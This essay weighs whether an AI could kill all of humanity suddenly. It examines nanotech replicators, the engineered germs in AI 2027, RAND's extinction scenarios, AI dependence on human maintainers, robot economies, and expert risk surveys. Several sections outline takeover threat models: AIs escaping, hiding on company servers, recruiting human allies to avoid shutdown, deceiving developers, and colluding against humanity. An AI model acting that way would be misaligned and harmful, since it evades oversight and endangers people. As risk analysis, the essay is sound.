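A diamond machine the size of a bacterium would contain roughly 180 billion atoms. If each reaction placed two atoms, building the machine at one reaction a second would take about 2,800 years. At Drexler's million reactions a second it would take about a day, so whether such machines could multiply quickly depends on reaching a speed that nobody has come near. They would also have to make far fewer errors. If each step were 97 per cent reliable, only about one attempt in twenty would complete a hundred steps without a mistake.

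### Does it matter if the example fails?

Defenders of Yudkowsky's argument reply, correctly, that living cells prove small replicators are possible. Some bacteria can double in about twenty minutes. titotal thinks it more than 95 per cent likely that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria could exist, but he does not know how much more impressive. Biology shows that replicators can work in water, with soft materials and plenty of nutrients, but not that a diamond replicator could run on air and sunlight.

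Others say the example was only meant as an illustration. In comments on a copy of *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* on the forum LessWrong, readers compared the example to warning that a saboteur will sink a ship and, when asked how, suggesting that he might blow up the boilers. If an engineer then shows that the boilers are safe, the saboteur may still find another way. Another reader replied that refuting the example should lower confidence in the warning at least a little, especially when people have offered the same example many times.

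Both sides have a point about the general claim that AI could defeat humanity. The claim that everyone would die in the same second depends much more on the example of self-replicating machines. An AI might have many ways to win slowly, but very few people have described any way to kill everyone at once. If such machines cannot exist, an engineered germ is the only other detailed proposal.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, made the strongest reply in the comments on titotal's article. He agreed that human scientists would probably not build such machines soon, but asked whether a million superintelligences could do it within a few years. His "wild guess" was a 50 per cent chance of some very powerful nanofactory, and only 5 per cent that it would be made of diamondoid. titotal thought it would take longer, because the AIs would still have to run experiments. If they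 relied on people for laboratory work, they could work only at human speed, and an automated laboratory would take years to build.

Neither man had much evidence for his numbers, and Kokotajlo said so. He was imagining superintelligences with an obedient nation working for them, and he conceded that the project would probably be "significantly harder if covert". An AI with a nation working for it already has much of the power that a surprise attack is supposed to win.

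### The germ in AI 2027

AI 2027, which a team of forecasters published in April 2025, tells a fictional story about a race between the United States and China. Researchers at an American company called OpenBrain discover that their AI has been lying to them. In one of the story's two endings, the company carries on because China is only a few months behind.

Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) quotes the AI 2027 scenario, in which an AI called Consensus-1 is covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels by 2030, and people are in its way. It releases a dozen engineered germs that quietly infect almost everyone, then triggers them. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors.

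The story is a scenario rather than evidence that such a germ can exist. The attack is also less sudden than it first appears, because Consensus-1 expands in plain view for about three months beforehand, and people have already lost control of the world by the time it attacks. The deaths take hours, and the AI still needs drones afterwards because the germs miss some people.

Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls this kind of biological doom "far from the slam-dunk" that the scenario describes. He objects that the story gives AI superpowers to only one side, and argues that a world advanced enough to build Consensus-1 should also have much better ways to detect and block disease. In *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a forum discussion of his essay, Kokotajlo replies that humanity in this ending never learns to make AIs loyal. If so, people could not trust the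 systems meant to protect them. His reply works within the story, but some defences, such as filtering the air in buildings, do not need a superintelligence to run them.

### How fast do epidemics kill?

No known epidemic has killed people at anything like the speed in AI 2027.

| Epidemic | Period | Approximate toll |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death in Europe | About five years in the 14th century | More than a third of Europe's people |
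| Influenza from 1918 | About two years, with most deaths in a few months | 1 to 5 per cent of humanity |
| HIV/AIDS | More than four decades | Over 40 million people |
| Covid-19 | Several years | Less than 1 per cent of humanity |

Even a disease that spread very efficiently would need time to reach everyone. If the number of infected people doubled every three days, one case would take 33 doublings, or 99 days, to become eight billion. Real spread would be slower, because infected people would meet fewer and fewer people who could still catch the disease.

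For the same reason, an epidemic usually ends before it reaches everyone. In the standard simple model, the share of people who are eventually infected, *z*, satisfies

*z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*),

where *R* is the number of people each case infects at the start. If *R* is 3, roughly the figure for the first form of Covid-19, about 94 per cent of people catch the disease and nearly 500 million never do. The model assumes that everybody mixes freely. Remote communities and people who isolate themselves would make the real number of uninfected people higher, though a more contagious disease would leave fewer.

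Toby Walsh describes another limit in CNA. He says that, as a rule of biology, viruses that spread easily are typically less deadly, because people who die quickly have little time to infect others. He also thinks modern medicine and sanitation would make even the plague much less deadly today.

This tendency has exceptions. Without treatment, HIV kills nearly everyone it infects, but it spread around the world because people usually stay well for years first. One could reply to Walsh that a designer could deliberately make a germ that spreads while it is harmless and kills only later. The virus in Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable works this way, and so do the germs in AI 2027.

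A delay alone would not make everyone die at the same moment. Untreated HIV, for example, kills some people within a few years and others after more than twenty. Simultaneous death would also need a common trigger. A trigger from outside the body would also have to reach everyone, just as missiles or drones would.

Evolution would make it hard for a germ to keep a dormant lethal function. A germ that copies itself in billions of people will mutate, and natural selection does not preserve a function that doesn't help the germ spread. A superintelligence might find a way around this, but no public experiment has shown a germ that stays harmless across a large population and then kills when triggered.

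It is less clear whether people would notice the spread. Most of us carry viruses that never make us noticeably ill, so a silent infection could spread widely. But hospitals and public health agencies now sequence genes from many samples, and a single laboratory could detect the same unfamiliar germ in patients on several continents.

### Can today's AI help to make a biological weapon?

Walsh cites researchers at Stanford University who used an AI model trained on genetic sequences to create 16 new viruses that infect bacteria, not people. The result shows that AI can design a working virus, but making a variant of such a simple virus is far easier than designing a human disease with a delay and a trigger.

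Language models also do well on written tests. *AI and biological risk* reports that AI outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialities.

Success on paper may not carry over to the laboratory. In 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks representing stages of work with viruses. Half could use the internet and language models from mid-2025, and the other half could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the other group.

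The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success about a quarter less likely or more than twice as likely. The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but it is much less reassuring about newer models or people who already have training.

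Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn against relying on a barrier to making weapons called tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists supposedly cannot learn from written instructions. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemistry to make an explosive, and argue that flawed safety tests could create false confidence. Their warning is compatible with the trial, because a few determined people may succeed where most beginners fail.

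Developers now describe a more serious risk. OpenAI's February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex treats the model as "High" capability in biology, the level for models that could help a beginner create a known biological threat. The company's highest level, "Critical", is for models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. In June, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 stated that, without its safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

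These are the companies' assessments of their own products, and they mainly concern AI helping people make weapons. A misaligned AI trying to make one on its own would still need laboratories and people or machines to work in them. Even so, AI-assisted biological attacks that kill thousands or millions of people are a realistic concern. Such attacks would not require a hidden trigger, and the deaths would not have to be simultaneous.

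### Which assumptions are the weakest?

| What simultaneous death needs | Self-replicating machines | Engineered germs |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon that can exist | Disputed | Unsupported: no known germ spreads harmlessly and then kills on cue |
| Secret development | Unsupported | Disputed |
| A copy in or beside every person | Unsupported | Unsupported: known epidemics miss many people |
| A spread that nobody notices or stops | Unsupported | Disputed |
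| Death at the same moment | Unsupported | Refuted for natural diseases, unsupported for designed ones |

"Unsupported" means nobody has offered good evidence for these assumptions, though some may still turn out to be true. Evidence has refuted a few stronger claims on each side. Ordinary research did not produce molecular nanotechnology by 2010, and mechanical force can build small carbon structures atom by atom.

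An AI would need every assumption in a column to hold. If each of the five had a 50 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, which is very generous, the chance that all five held would be about 3 per cent. The assumptions about universal reach and simultaneous death probably deserve much lower odds. An AI that killed more slowly would not need the assumption of simultaneous death, and one that aimed only to cause a global catastrophe could also leave hundreds of millions of people uninfected.

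## Could any attack kill everyone, and would the AI survive it?

An attack that killed billions of people could still leave survivors in places that no weapon or disease had reached. The AI also runs on computers that people power, cool and repair. If it killed those people before machines could do their work, it would soon stop working.

### RAND's three scenarios

In May 2025 Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they tested the deliberately bold hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. One convincing scenario would refute it. The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered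 disease or deliberate heating of the planet, not whether it would try.

They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it exploded them over the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. This agrees with the famine studies, in which a billion or more people survive the worst case.

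A Lancet commission on threats to health was more pessimistic in October 2026. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports that the commission saw "extinction potential" in both nuclear war and the misuse of AI, though it considered both unlikely. The commission says famine would affect regions far from the fighting. This is good reason to expect deaths everywhere, but it doesn't show that everyone would starve, so RAND's conclusion still looks better supported.

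Disease came closer to meeting RAND's test. The team thought that a combination of germs could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI might spread it around the world quickly. But some communities would isolate themselves once they learned of the danger, and the AI would then have to reach and kill them. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team as saying it could not tell whether this was a likely route to extinction and "cannot rule out the possibility". According to the Los Angeles Times, RAND imagined humans overseeing and carrying out such an attack, rather than an AI acting alone.

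The heating scenario was the strongest challenge to the hypothesis. Faster warming from carbon dioxide would not cause extinction, since people could move to the poles. But factories can make much more powerful greenhouse gases that stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says that a few hundred million tonnes of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for humans. The team called this a true extinction threat and a potential refutation of its hypothesis, though it could not say what an AI would contribute.

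The quantities needed make this plan very hard to carry out in secret. One gas of this kind is sulphur hexafluoride, an insulator in electrical equipment. The world releases only about 9,000 tonnes of it a year, so making 300 million tonnes at that rate would take more than 30,000 years. An AI would need an enormous new chemical industry and a convincing explanation for it. It might store the gas and release it all at once, but if even 1 per cent leaked, monitoring stations would detect three million extra tonnes in the air. In 2018 scientists inferred from air measurements that somebody was making CFC-11, a banned gas, after emissions had risen by only about 13,000 tonnes a year.

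Vermeer may also underestimate how much gas an attacker would need. Over a century, 300 million tonnes of sulphur hexafluoride would trap roughly as much heat as seven trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, nearly three times what people have emitted since 1850. That could warm the planet by several degrees, which would be catastrophic, but people could probably still live in what are now the coldest regions unless the climate responded far more strongly than most models predict.

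None of RAND's three scenarios would be over quickly. The times below are rough estimates, not RAND's.

| Method | RAND's conclusion | How long the killing would take |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No plausible route to extinction | Under an hour for the first strikes, then months to years of famine |
| Engineered germs | Could not rule it out | Weeks or months, then a search for isolated survivors |
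| Powerful greenhouse gases | A true extinction threat, but AI's role is unclear | Probably decades, because the oceans warm slowly |

An AI could combine these methods. The team suggests that a disease would not have to kill more than 99 per cent of people if nuclear weapons then destroyed the surviving population centres. Using nuclear weapons would be faster than hunting down survivors one by one. But the world has far more villages than warheads, so the smallest communities would probably escape.

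The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, objects in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND's team gave no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to three methods. This is a fair criticism of any claim that AI could never cause extinction, since the three methods don't include others that have been proposed, such as Yudkowsky's self-replicating machines. RAND's study is more useful as evidence about speed, because it covers some of the deadliest methods people already understand, and none could kill everyone suddenly.

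### The last survivors

Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover eventually.

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors out of eight billion |
|---|---|
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.999% | 80,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |
| 99.99999% | 800 |

To leave only 4,000 people, an attack would have to kill all but one person in every two million.

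It also matters where the survivors are. If a disease spared one person in a million at random, a city of ten million would have ten survivors, who might never find one another. An island the disease had not reached would still have its families, boats and gardens. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe causes extinction only if the people who remain cannot sustain themselves or reproduce. A few thousand people who survived together in an isolated place would therefore have much better prospects than a few thousand scattered survivors.

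In a 2018 study in *Nature*, Daniel Weiss and colleagues estimated that about four in five people live within an hour's journey of a city. More than a billion people live further away, some much further. Tristan da Cunha, an island in the South Atlantic, has about 240 inhabitants and no airport, and is about a week by ship from Cape Town. The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, attack visitors who try to land. The campaign group Survival International counts nearly 200 other Indigenous groups who avoid contact with outsiders, most of them in the Amazon. About a thousand people spend the winter in Antarctica, and submarine crews stay at sea for months.

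Some of these people would not last long by themselves. Antarctic stations cannot grow enough food, and submarines must eventually return to port. Islanders and forest peoples who produce their own food are much more likely to survive without the outside world.

Isolation has protected whole populations before. When the 1918 influenza reached the Pacific, the governor of American Samoa closed its ports, and nobody there is known to have died of it. Nearby Western Samoa let a ship carrying infected passengers land, and the disease killed about a fifth of the population. Isolation can also fail, as it did when Covid-19 reached a Chilean base in Antarctica in December 2020, probably with a supply ship.

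80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* says that societies have recovered from pandemics that killed as many as half of their people, and that there is reasonable debate about whether an engineered one could cause extinction. The people who are easiest to kill die first, so those who remain are likely to be remote, immune or very careful, and will often know by then that something is wrong. An AI that relied on germs would need another way to find and kill them.

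Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, break a catastrophe of this kind into five steps: an AI causes serious harm, the harm spreads, attempts to stop it fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and people fail to preserve enough to recover. They argue that each step needs its own evidence. A convincing argument that AI could cause civilisation to collapse would therefore not prove that people would fail to preserve enough to recover.

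The RAND team suggests that extinction might follow long after the attack, because a small, scattered population would be far more vulnerable to the next disaster. This is possible, but people lived in small numbers for most of the species' roughly 300,000 years and survived many natural disasters. Later generations would be in much greater danger if the AI were still there to attack them.

### Who would keep the computers running?

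Vermeer and colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the goal of killing everyone
- control of key physical systems
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection
- the ability to keep working without human maintainers

They think an AI's attempt would fail without all four. It is doubtful that the first, having extinction as a goal, is always necessary, because an AI that covered the world's farmland with factories could kill everyone without aiming to. The last is harder to dispute, because an AI that had to hunt down isolated survivors would still need working computers after most of the people who maintain them had died.

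An essay from AI Impacts calls the murder of all humans "suicide" for the AI. AI systems depend on people to run power stations, replace broken parts and make the replacements. GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, last about five to seven years. Their supply chain is one of the most complicated in the world, and a few companies in different countries carry out each stage. Much of what these companies know isn't written down, so new engineers learn it by working beside experienced ones.

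Most data centres would probably lose power within a week or two, though this is hard to estimate because no country has ever left its grid unattended. A coal-fired power station typically has about a day's fuel in its bunkers, and then somebody must bring in more from the yard. Dams, wind farms and gas plants might run for longer. But if nobody were managing the grid, a fault could spread as quickly as it did in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, and no engineers would be left to restart the system. Data centres usually have enough battery power for a few minutes and enough diesel for one to three days.

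An AI might learn all the necessary jobs before attacking, but AI Impacts argues that it could not be confident of its skills without practising them. People would notice an AI making chips or maintaining its own power grid much more easily than they could tell whether it was lying about its goals. The AI could instead try to persuade or force skilled workers to help, but it would need the cooperation of particular people all over the world and could not simply pick those who were easiest to influence.

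A reader commenting on the essay complains that it never tries to solve these problems from the AI's point of view and overlooks obvious partial solutions. One is to run far fewer computers. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assumes in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that a human-level AI would need about 10¹⁴ calculations a second. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, can do roughly ten times as many. If that assumption is right, a thousand H100s could do the work of several thousand people on one to two megawatts, which a small solar farm with batteries could supply. A superintelligence might need much more, but it would not have to keep all the world's data centres running.

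The AI would also have the world's existing chips. If it ran a thousand at a time and kept the rest as spares, it might not need a chip factory for decades. The supply chain is therefore a weaker reason to doubt that the AI would survive, at least if it is willing to run on so few chips.

Repairs are a more immediate problem, because software cannot replace a broken cooling pump or clear a fallen tree from a power line. It can deal with many other faults by itself. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, but engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. An AI that wanted to outlive humanity by more than a few weeks or months would still need robots for physical repairs.

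### Robots first

Alexey Turchin, a writer on existential risk, argues for the claim in his title, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. He says nanotechnology would let an AI both kill everyone at once and carry on afterwards without human workers or electricity grids.

Turchin then asks what an AI could do if neither nanotechnology nor superintelligence were possible. In his scenario, an AI secretly takes over one country, perhaps as the adviser to a puppet leader. It builds a robotic economy there, then attacks the rest of the world with germs, nuclear weapons and drones. Many of the robots would be humanoid so they could operate machines designed for people. He guesses that building this economy might take about a year, that chip factories would be the main difficulty, and that the economy would have to become comparable in size to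 the whole world's.

A year seems far too short. TSMC, the world's leading maker of advanced chips, took more than three years to bring its first Arizona factory from groundbreaking to full production. An AI would have to double the number of humanoid robots roughly every three weeks to get from the 13,000 or so shipped in 2025 to a billion within a year.

People might build many of the robots a hostile AI would need. In a paper on robotics, RAND researchers raise the possibility that millions of robots in ordinary use could be only "a software update away" from serving such an AI. If companies had already filled their factories, warehouses and power stations with robots, the AI would not need to build its own in secret. That would remove one of the strongest reasons to expect warning, because people would see the robots arrive and regard them as useful.

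Robots could solve both of the AI's problems, since the same machines might repair its computers and search islands and forests for survivors. But building a robotic economy would take years, and Turchin accepts that hiding it could be difficult. He thinks the AI's country would be most vulnerable to attack during this stage, and that other AIs might use the time to take over other countries.

The faster the AI intends to kill, the more it must finish in advance. If an epidemic took several months, the AI could use surviving workers and keep building robots in the meantime. If everyone died in the same second, the robots would have to take over every essential job immediately, without ever having done them all together.

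### An AI in no hurry

The Existential Risk Observatory thinks RAND asked the wrong question, because conquerors seldom kill everyone they want to rule. In May 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German aircraft bombed Rotterdam, killing about 1,150 people, or roughly one in every 8,000 people in the country. The Observatory argues that an AI could likewise take control of humanity by killing relatively few people, and could then cause extinction by any means and "over any timespan". In a reply below *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*, a commenter adds that "there's no hurry", because an AI that had taken control would probably keep it and could have billions of years to carry out its plan.

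Conquering the Netherlands was harder than the example of Rotterdam suggests. The German army had already invaded the country, more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers had died, and the Dutch government continued the war from London. Germany also needed soldiers and Dutch officials to run the country afterwards. An AI would need something similar in every country it wanted to control.

The Observatory is right, though, that taking control requires far fewer deaths than extinction. Its argument also accounts for the AI's dependence on people, since a ruling AI could keep workers alive until it had enough robots to replace them, and then take as long as it needed to find the last survivors.

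This argument keeps the claim that AI could eventually cause extinction but gives up the claim that it would do so suddenly. It also removes one of the AI's main reasons for killing, since people who had permanently lost control could neither switch it off nor build a rival. An AI might still kill them because it wanted their land, or let them die through neglect, but those motives would need separate arguments. Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanent loss of control, in which people might remain alive and even prosperous, as a different outcome from extinction.

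No AI has yet shown that it could take control in the first place. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios cites, says that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. The report came out in February, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it does not cover the year's most serious incidents. But breaking into one company's computers falls far short of taking control of the world.

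### Winning by numbers

In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs no more intelligent than people would defeat humanity through their numbers. By "defeat" he means that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, so his argument doesn't depend on a weapon that reaches every human. He also thinks they could plausibly come to control more resources than people do.

AIs would first need somewhere safe from shutdown. Karnofsky suggests that they could use money, threats or promises to recruit human allies, who would rent servers and buy land for a headquarters. Because people would officially own it, the authorities would find it hard to recognise as an AI base. AIs might also hide on a company's own computers by appearing to do profitable work. From a secure base they could earn more money, build factories and robots, and acquire weapons. Eventually, governments might hesitate to attack the headquarters,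 as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

Karnofsky doesn't think people could avoid the danger just by running very few AIs. If most of the world's computers were doing other work, an escaped AI could hack or rent some of them, make copies of itself and face little competition. He also rejects the idea that AIs belonging to different companies and governments would keep one another in check, because in his scenario the AIs side with each other against humanity. His argument relies heavily on that assumption. If the AIs had conflicting goals, some might help people instead, and any AI that tried to recruit others would risk exposure.

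His argument is easier to believe than one that depends on nanotechnology, because it requires no new science. But his AIs would have to buy land, build factories and win over allies, which would take months or years. Open conflict might still begin quickly enough to surprise most people, but it would be a war, with territory to capture and armies to defeat. Nothing in his account suggests that everyone would die at once.

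### An AI that miscalculates, or does not care

The argument that an AI would need robots before it attacked assumes that the AI wants to survive and judges its chances correctly. But an AI might overestimate how well its robots could do human jobs. It might also expect its developers to delete it anyway, in which case the risk of losing its power supply would not deter it.

AI Impacts accepts that some systems may not value their own survival, and compares an attack by one of them to murder-suicide, which some people commit. But it argues that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize power. Still, an AI might have a goal it could achieve before its computers failed, or might follow the instructions of a person who wanted everyone dead. Self-preservation therefore makes a premature attack less likely but doesn't rule it out.

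Such an attack could come with much less warning than the others, because the AI wouldn't first spend years building robots. But it would also be much less likely to cause extinction. The RAND team expects that once enough people had died, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The AI could then no longer direct drones to remote islands or release a second disease. To kill everyone, it would need a weapon that could keep killing without it, such as Yudkowsky's self-replicating machines or a germ that infected every person on Earth. Nobody has shown that either can exist.

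## What do experts' probability estimates say about sudden catastrophe?

Many AI researchers have estimated the chance that AI will destroy humanity. The best-known estimates count any method, and nearly all count any speed. Many also include outcomes in which most people survive. None is specifically about people dying within seconds, or about an AI that seizes cars, missiles or power stations.

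| Who gave the estimate | What would have to happen | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | More than 10% |
| Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, 2026 | Extinction, or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation | Within ten years | About one in three |
| 1,489 AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction, or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power | No deadline in most versions | Median 10%, mean 18% |
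| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 2100 | Median 3% |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

### Individual researchers

Hubinger published his figure in September 2026, in support of Jacob Coxon's warning. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that the figure is his personal view, not Anthropic's, and that he considers the risk from today's models low. He worries instead about superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve themselves, according to Western Standard's *Anthropic AI researcher warns 'AI could kill all humans' within 'next decade'*.

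Turner gave his estimate at a conference in New Delhi in October. NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years* reports it as the chance that AI will kill humanity without anyone instructing it to, and quotes him as saying, "It depends on what we do next". NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* gives the broader version in the table, and says he called the number an intuitive assessment, not the output of a formal model. The two versions differ a lot, because civilisation could go badly wrong while most people survived.

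Headlines often blur the distinction between losing control of AI and human extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". People could lose control permanently without dying out, so his statement is not a forecast of extinction.

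Other researchers' estimates do refer to extinction. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the probability at 10 per cent or more, which he calls "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss. Both men took part in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article, reports that Palisade says the participants are not representative. Palisade found them through its own contacts, and a disproportionate number work on safety.

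### What AI Impacts asked

AI Impacts surveys a much broader group, researchers who have published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Its main question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Because this includes disempowerment without extinction, a researcher who expects AI to rule over a large, healthy human population could answer 90 per cent.

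*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a median answer of 5 per cent in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that the median had risen to 10 per cent. The mean rose less, from about 16 to 18 per cent. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a fairly small change of opinion can double the median from 5 to 10 per cent.

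The mean is well above the median because about a quarter of respondents put the risk at 25 per cent or more. The survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their research. Everyone also answered before the incidents of 2026.

Small changes in a question's wording can have large effects on the answers. In 2023 some researchers answered a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. Their median estimate was 10 per cent, twice the median for the broader question about extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way, even though the narrower outcome cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that many respondents did not think carefully about which events each question covered.

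Questions about dates show the same problem. *Thousands of AI Authors* asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could fully automate every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, notes that the two median dates were more than 69 years apart. In the 2024 survey the gap was still 56 years.

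Estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who chose to attend an event on AI risk at Harvard. Before the event, their mean answer to nearly the same question was 50.5 per cent.

A researcher who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance may still worry more about something else. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns. Only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio.

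### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, collects predictions from experts and from superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting competitions. Of the estimates in the table, those from its 2022 tournament come closest to covering extinction alone, because the question left out disempowerment and set a threshold of 5,000 survivors. The superforecasters' low figure is less reassuring because they underestimated how fast AI would advance. On average they gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did so in July of that year.

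The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports what a panel said in May and June 2026 about the chance of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The panel considered a slow-progress scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it can by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 at 1 per cent in the slow scenario and 5 per cent in the rapid one.

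The five-year limit is the closest thing to a condition about speed in any of these estimates. It excludes a decline over several generations, but it includes a three-year famine and a four-month epidemic as well as a one-second attack. The threshold of 10 per cent, about 800 million people, is also far short of extinction.

The panel did consider particular causes for a much smaller event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70 per cent. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, and transport accidents ranked lower. So forecasters think AI could kill people through machines that already exist, but their high probabilities are for an event that might kill only dozens.

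MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that a panel of 272 experts considered 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. According to the University of Queensland (2026), an outcome counts as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights, so a wave of fraud could qualify without killing anyone.

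### From the broad event to the narrow one

An estimate for a broad event sets an upper limit for any narrower event within it. The two are related by

chance of the narrow event = chance of the broad event × chance of the narrow event if the broad one happens.

Suppose a researcher gives extinction or permanent disempowerment a 10 per cent chance, the median in the latest AI Impacts survey. Suppose she also believes the following, where the fractions are invented for illustration.

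- Half of such catastrophes would be extinctions, which leaves 5 per cent.
- In one extinction out of 20, everyone would die within seconds, which leaves 0.25 per cent.
- In one of those sudden extinctions out of ten, the AI would use cars, drones or other existing machines, which leaves 0.025 per cent, or one chance in 4,000.

Other people would choose very different fractions. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument might put the first two close to one and the last close to zero, because the AI in his scenario invents its own weapon. But no choice of fractions can raise the result above the original 10 per cent.

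The same calculation shows that someone can doubt a sudden end and still take the danger seriously. If this researcher became certain that nobody could ever die in the way Yudkowsky describes, her estimate for the broad event would fall only from 10 per cent to 9.75 per cent.

One published estimate separates takeover from extinction. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, guesses that if AI took over, about half of the people then alive would die as a result, and the chance of extinction would be about 25 per cent. His extinction figure covers the 300 years after the takeover, so he is not assuming that extinction would be instant.

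A survey that asked directly about everyone dying in the same second might not produce a reliable answer. Psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a more general one that includes it. This may be why the narrower question in the 2023 survey got a higher median than the broader one.

### Are the numbers worth anything?

Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, calls percentage predictions of doom "absolutely unscientific" in the AFP article carried by Prothom Alo. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that the public will mistake a figure from Anthropic's head of alignment science for an expert estimate, even though nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one.

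Both are right that these numbers differ from ordinary forecasts. If a weather forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of rain on a hundred days, anyone can check whether it rained on about ten of them. Nobody can check Hubinger's figure this way, and humanity's survival to 2036 would not prove him wrong. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, as saying that "nobody knows how to estimate it", but that 10 per cent within a decade is "not an unreasonable estimate".

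AI Impacts' *FAQ* offers two replies. The first is that governments already rely on guesses about the future when they decide whether to regulate a technology, and it is better to hear the guesses of well-informed people than to rely on unstated ones. The second is that the surveys disprove the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried. The *FAQ* recommends treating the survey answers as rough estimates, which seems right. They are therefore much stronger evidence that the risk deserves attention than that its probability is 10 per cent rather than 3 or 20 per cent.

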